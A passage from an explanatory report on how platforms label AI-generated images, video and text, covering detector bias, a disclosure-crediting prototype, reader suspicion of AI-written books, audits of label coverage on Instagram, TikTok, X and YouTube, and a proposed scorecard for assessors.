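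Errors are also unlikely to affect all creators equally. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which text detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and another study in which a detector based on GPT-2, an early language model, more often flagged Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic. Those studies tested older detectors on text, while Meta's rule covers images, video and audio. But a detector could likewise misclassify a photographer's work repeatedly because of their usual lighting or editing style.

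### Crediting AI use in detail

A platform can penalize creators for hiding their use of AI, but it can also try to make disclosure more rewarding. *Unspectacular Feed*, a November 2026 paper from the MIT Media Lab, describes a prototype social feed built around "crediting". One creator interviewed for its design had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but had not disclosed it, fearing that people would assume the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past.

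In the prototype, creators pick an AI technique from a list for each post and can add the purpose, the model, a summary of the prompts and the original picture. They can also outline the parts of the image that AI changed. Viewers can open this record, see any later corrections and blur the AI-altered parts. Each profile shows what percentage of posts involved AI and what percentage the creator disclosed, so viewers can see whether the creator regularly discloses AI use.

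The researchers tested the design with 15 creators and 15 viewers. The creators imagined that they edited an Instagram magazine and uploaded three pictures related to the US–Iran conflict, with notes from invented reporters on how AI was used. Their answers suggest that the design is appealing but also burdensome.

| Creators' response | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The effort required adds credibility | 11 |
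| The requirement is proportionate | 12 |
| Crediting is time-consuming | 7 |
| Detailed disclosure could discourage future AI use | 8 |
| Comfortable sharing prompts and chat logs in the task | 13 |
| Concerned that others would reuse their prompts | 7 |

The median creator spent about 17 minutes in the app, including pauses and waiting, or nearly six minutes per picture. That might suit a magazine but not someone who posts several times a day. The privacy concerns are also reasonable. An artist interviewed earlier regarded prompts as proprietary creative work, and a chat log can reveal a client's plans or personal details unrelated to the picture. A short summary, which the prototype allows, would usually give viewers enough information.

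More detailed disclosures were not reliably more accurate, and a long, confident record can look thorough even when it is wrong. All 15 creators received the same fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike, but only nine described it as a simulated scene. Two called the AI use "visual enhancement", and one creator chose "audio cleanup" for all three pictures, though none had sound. Nine creators attached a source image to another picture that had come without any original. The researchers don't claim that anyone was lying.

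A dishonest creator could exploit this by disclosing only a small AI edit in a picture that AI had made from scratch. The prototype's detector would not expose the lie, because it only checks whether AI was involved. In the researchers' tests, the detector also caught only 35% of partly edited images, compared with 73% of fully generated ones.

In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with how a post disclosed AI but had little trust in what it showed. One said they inherently trusted AI content less, even when the publisher volunteered that it was AI. That is a sensible reaction to a fake picture of a war, but it means that crediting creators for disclosing AI doesn't remove the disclosure penalty. The profile may be a better reward for creators, since 11 viewers said it helped them assess a creator's reputation.

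The study can't show whether that reward is large enough, because its creators were playing a role for a fixed payment and had no followers or income to lose by disclosing AI use. A better test would offer crediting to creators with real accounts and measure whether they disclose more AI use and keep their audiences.

### Suspicion where there is no label

Readers sometimes suspect AI even when creators don't disclose it. Amazon asks authors to disclose AI-generated content in books they self-publish through it, but doesn't show their answers to shoppers. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books to see what readers conclude for themselves.

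Overall, 38 of these reviews (4.4%) appeared to accuse the book of being AI-written, though closer reading showed that two of them made no such claim. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories. The 35.1% represents only 13 of 37 reviews, all of them about three books, so it doesn't show that a third of critical readers suspect such books in general.

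Some readers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or AI-made pictures in a colouring book. Others used "AI" as an insult. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations came with no evidence, and two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. When readers complained strongly of shallow content, they also blamed AI in 13.0% of reviews of books about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% of reviews of gardening, history and self-help books. AI books may contain more AI writing, but their subject may also make readers more likely to suspect it.

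Dibia calls this an implicit disclosure penalty, because readers judge a book as they might if it carried an AI label. But the study can't separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of bad writing. Reviewers who mentioned AI also complained more about shallow content and poor presentation, and may have disliked the book before they thought of AI.

Readers' suspicion that AI wrote a book didn't seem to hurt its sales rank much, at least among books that were already bestsellers. The book with the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its 18 critical reviews in the sample said AI had written it. An author who hides AI use may therefore lose little when readers guess correctly. Authors who wrote every word themselves have nothing to disclose and no easy way to answer a wrong guess.

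Dibia suggests that marketplaces look for books that several reviewers accuse independently and with concrete evidence. In this sample, that test would have flagged four books and filtered out isolated insults. A marketplace could then ask those authors how they wrote their books before showing shoppers anything, since even several reviewers can be wrong or copy one another.

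## Auditing labels in practice

A label from a creator or a platform helps users only if it appears on the right posts. Outsiders can check this by uploading files they know to be AI-generated, by collecting posts and judging by eye which ones involve AI, or by reading what platforms publish about themselves.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading known files | Whether a platform labels a file whose history is certain | How many ordinary posts get labels, since creators may remove marks first |
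| Annotating a sample of posts | What share of the recognisable AI content in the sample has a label | How many convincing fakes have no label |
| Reading policies and official figures | What a platform promises, and what it reports having done | Whether the labels are on the right posts |

Policies are the weakest evidence because they show only what a company says it does. Gao and colleagues found that 18 of 40 platforms described labelling AI content on their public pages. Rijsbosch and colleagues used all three methods to audit Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026.

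### Uploading known files

On 21 September, the researchers asked each of ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Three tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. Free checking tools found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. The researchers posted the files publicly from an empty account and, after 24 hours, noted which ones the platform had labelled automatically. They then deleted all the files to limit how many real users saw them. YouTube received only the eight videos because it doesn't accept image uploads.

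| Platform | Uploads labelled | Examples of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | Both Kling AI files |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | Both OpenAI files |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Both Adobe files |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | The Grok and OpenAI videos |
| All four | 36 of 59 (61%) | |

This was an easy test, because nobody had cropped the files or stripped their marks. Even so, platforms labelled only 28 of the 38 uploads that carried a verifiable C2PA record. They labelled only four of the 11 uploads from Kling AI and HappyHorse, whose metadata uses a different mark. Luma's files had only a visible watermark, yet Instagram labelled one and YouTube another, so these platforms probably use evidence besides the marks the researchers could read.

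The test can't show how often platforms label real photographs by mistake, because every file was AI-generated. An auditor should upload real photographs too, including some with trivial edits like those that triggered Meta's mistaken labels in 2024. If a platform wrongly labels none of 300 varied photographs, the auditor can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such photographs is below 1%.

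Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to check which of the original marks remained. The platforms had stripped most of them, although Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise files they had recognised before. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the file. If someone downloads a labelled video from a platform other than TikTok and reposts it, the next platform may therefore have much less evidence that the video is AI-generated.

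### Judging posts by hand

The researchers searched each platform for 20 keywords to find out what happens to ordinary posts. Fifteen related to risks that the DSA covers, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". The researchers had to scrape the posts because the data that platforms offer them doesn't include AI labels. After removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several items, they had 10,722 posts.

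Three of the researchers then annotated 500 randomly selected posts, 400 from the risk-related searches and 100 from the AI-related ones. They first looked for clear signs that the picture had been generated or manipulated. If they found any, they applied the EU's deepfake criteria from the viewpoint of a person with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed.

The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, including 43 from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. If the 43 were a random sample of such deepfakes, the 95% confidence interval for the labeled share would be about 20% to 47%. The counts for individual platforms are too small to rank the platforms. The abstract describes the labels as "platform-applied", but creators may have added some of them with the platform's own tool.

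View counts were available for 59 deepfakes from both kinds of search. The median was 160,000 and the average 8 million, so a few posts drew most of the audience. The published figures don't separate labelled deepfakes from unlabelled ones, although the share of views that went to labelled posts could be very different from the share of posts labelled. If a platform labels nine deepfakes with 10,000 views each and misses one with 10 million, it has labelled 90% of the posts, but those posts account for less than 1% of the views.

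The full collection shows how platforms display labels and, for two of them, who applied them.

| Platform | Posts from risk-related searches with a label | Labels visible without opening the description | Labels applied by creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5% | 82% | Unknown |

Instagram may label more posts than X because it finds a larger share of its AI content or because it has more AI content. Nobody annotated the full collection to find out which, so the first column does not measure how well each platform finds AI content.

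### How far to trust the annotators

After all three annotators had judged the first 50 posts, pairs of them judged the rest. The pairs agreed 84% of the time on whether an item was a deepfake. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies a chance agreement of about 51%. By a common rule of thumb, 0.68 is substantial agreement, but trained people with the same detailed instructions still often disagreed at first. They settled every disagreement by discussion.

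Both annotators in a pair can agree and still be wrong, since a convincing fake can fool them both. Five posts in which they found no clear signs of AI had a platform label. Either the platform had evidence the annotators couldn't see or it had labelled real footage, and the audit doesn't show which. If the annotators missed ten more deepfakes and none had a label, coverage would be 26% instead of 33%. If platforms had used hidden marks to label most of the missed deepfakes, coverage would be above 33%.

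The annotation rules may also have made coverage look better than it was. Annotators could use captions, account names and visible watermarks as evidence of AI, so they were more likely to recognise a fake if its maker had disclosed it. The sample excluded deepfakes that platforms had already removed, which may make the platforms look worse. The posts also depended on the researchers' keywords and each platform's recommendation system, so the 33% figure does not describe any platform as a whole.

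### Earlier audits

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics, had annotators judge pictures without seeing labels or hashtags, so these clues could not influence them. The study covered the top 30 results for hashtags such as #health and #trump on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and creators or TikTok had disclosed roughly half of it. On TikTok, 17% of posts that mixed AI and real footage had a disclosure, compared with 53% of wholly AI-made posts. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI posts had a label.

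The group also found a case where a label was lost in re-sharing. A YouTube channel had properly disclosed that its clip of a huge explosion was AI-made, but someone then posted the clip on TikTok without a label and presented it as real footage from Iran.

A second investigation, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted AI content almost exclusively. This made it easier to tell which posts needed a label, but such accounts don't represent ordinary users. Of 43,798 posts collected between mid-August and mid-September 2025, 55% had no disclosure, and TikTok's own label appeared on only 1.38%. 10% of the accounts labelled their posts consistently.

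Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, instead tested platforms by uploading content. In its first audit, in October 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools. For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

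### Has labelling improved?

Instagram's labeling rate seems to have risen from 14% in March to 82% in September, but the two tests differed. Indicator used three companies' tools and Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten. Indicator also found that results depended on the device used for the upload. Six of Instagram's 14 labels in September seem to have appeared only in the post's description, so counting only labels on the post itself would have given a rate of 47%.

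A fairer comparison uses only the tools that both audits tested. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five files are too few to establish a precise rate, but this result would be very unlikely if Instagram still labelled only one in seven, so it has probably improved. According to IPTC, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in Indicator's March audit, but it missed the one OpenAI video in September. That may mean YouTube got worse, or only that the video came from a different OpenAI tool.

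Audits of ordinary posts are even harder to compare. AI Forensics looked for any AI imagery and counted hashtags and captions as disclosures, while Rijsbosch and colleagues' 33% covers only deepfakes and excludes captions. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation had a visible label. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers examined random samples from six platforms, weighted by how many people had seen each post. The 16.5% is half the later 33%, but misinformation and deepfakes are different categories, and the later figure may include labels hidden in descriptions.

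The clearest change is that creators apply a smaller share of the labels. In June 2025, they had applied all but one of the labels that AI Forensics found on TikTok. By August 2026, their share was 37%. The searches differed here too, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

Auditors can also start from fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed. *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* (Frances-Wright and Meyer, 2024) did this before the 2024 US election and found that platforms were failing to remove or properly label even widely debunked items. This method leaves little doubt about what is fake, but it tests platforms only on famous cases, which they have the best chance of catching.

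### Why the EU's moderation database says little about labels

Sekwenz searched the EU's public database of platforms' moderation decisions for "synthetic media" and found about 153 million entries from September 2023 to April 2026. About 130 million recorded removals, 19 million demotions, and only 1.42 million (0.9%) labels.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that platforms must submit an entry, called a statement of reasons, when they remove or restrict something because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The Commission's *API and Schema* lists "labelled content" as one of the restrictions a platform can report. An ordinary "AI info" tag on a lawful holiday video restricts nothing, so the platform has no reason to report it. The 1% figure is therefore not the share of AI content that platforms label.

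This leaves out many labelled videos. According to AI Forensics, TikTok announced in 2025 that 1.3 billion of its videos were labelled as AI-generated, about 900 times the number of label entries Sekwenz found for all platforms together. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied, only Instagram and X seem to use the "synthetic media" tag.

The tag also doesn't show why a platform acted. The platform may have removed an AI-generated picture for nudity or fraud, just as it would have removed a photograph. The database doesn't contain the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether a label was correct. It also has no entries for posts that platforms missed. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) adds that early studies found significant problems that limited the database's practical use.

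TikTok's figure of 1.3 billion covers only the AI videos the platform knows about. Useful official figures would include the number of labels by source, how many of those labels creators challenged, how many the platform withdrew, and an estimate, based on a random check of unlabelled posts, of how many AI posts it missed.

### Text, search and ranking

The audits by AI Forensics, Indicator, and Rijsbosch and colleagues focus on images and video. Rijsbosch and colleagues leave text and audio to future work. AI Forensics studied search results, but only by checking the labels on posts inside two apps. It did not test whether a search engine discloses that AI wrote a summary or explains why one result ranks above another.

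Text needs a different method because it has no visual errors, such as a sixth finger or a missing shadow, for annotators to find. Auditors could publish articles written by people and by AI, keeping a record of how each was drafted, and check which ones get a label. For AI summaries, they could repeat a fixed set of searches and record whether the notice appears every time and whether the links support each claim.

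Outsiders can partly test the explanation in a ranking notice. If a video in a feed is labeled "You see this because you watched three swimming videos", an auditor can set up several pairs of identical accounts and play the swimming videos on only one account in each pair. If the recommended video then appears just as often on the other accounts, the explanation is probably wrong. A claim that nobody paid for a result is much harder to test from outside, because only the companies can see the contracts.

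### A scorecard for assessors

The seven measures below cover what a user needs from a labelling system. The last column gives figures from Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit where available.

| Measure | How to calculate it | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of high-risk items | Labelled deepfakes ÷ all deepfakes in a sample on risky topics, by posts and by views | 33% of posts; unknown by views |
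| Correctness of labels | Labelled items that really meet the platform's rule ÷ all labelled items checked | Unknown |
| AI share among unlabelled items | AI items without a label ÷ all items without a label | Roughly 8%, counting only deepfakes from risk-related searches |
| Visibility | Labels shown on the post itself ÷ all labels | 60% on Instagram, 82% on YouTube, 100% on TikTok and X |
| Survival after re-sharing | Labelled test files that still get a label when someone downloads and reposts them | Unknown; most original marks disappeared |
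| User comprehension | People who correctly say what AI did ÷ everyone shown the post, including those who missed the label | Not tested |
| Time to correct errors | Median time from a complaint to a correction, for wrong and missing labels separately | Not tested |

The 8% estimate combines the 29 unlabelled deepfakes among the 400 annotated posts with the roughly 9% of posts from risk-related searches that had a label. The true share of AI items is higher, because the estimate leaves out AI content that isn't a deepfake and any fakes the annotators missed.

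Auditors have paid too little attention to whether labels are correct. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's Covid-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite containing harmless information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. An auditor who looked only for missing warnings would have overlooked the more common problem. Auditors could check AI labels in the same way by asking a random sample of creators whose content is labelled for original camera files or drafts. Some won't reply, so the results should show how many cases remain unresolved.

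Auditors can easily use test accounts to measure how long a platform takes to correct labelling errors. One account posts a real photograph and appeals when the platform wrongly labels it, while another reports an unlabelled AI image. The auditor should also record whether the platform explained its decision, since Sekwenz argues that users need to know which elements the platform identified as AI-made and what consequences the label has.

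Assessors shouldn't add the seven results into one grade, because a platform could then make up for failing to label most deepfakes by displaying its few labels well. They also need bigger samples, with up to 384 deepfakes to estimate coverage to within five percentage points. At the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfakes, assessors would have to annotate about 3,600 posts from risk-related searches, nine times as many as the researchers did.

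To measure change over time, auditors should repeat the test with the same files, devices and counting rules, and add files from new AI tools as a separate group. They should keep some files secret, because a platform could otherwise learn to recognise the test files without getting better at labelling other content.
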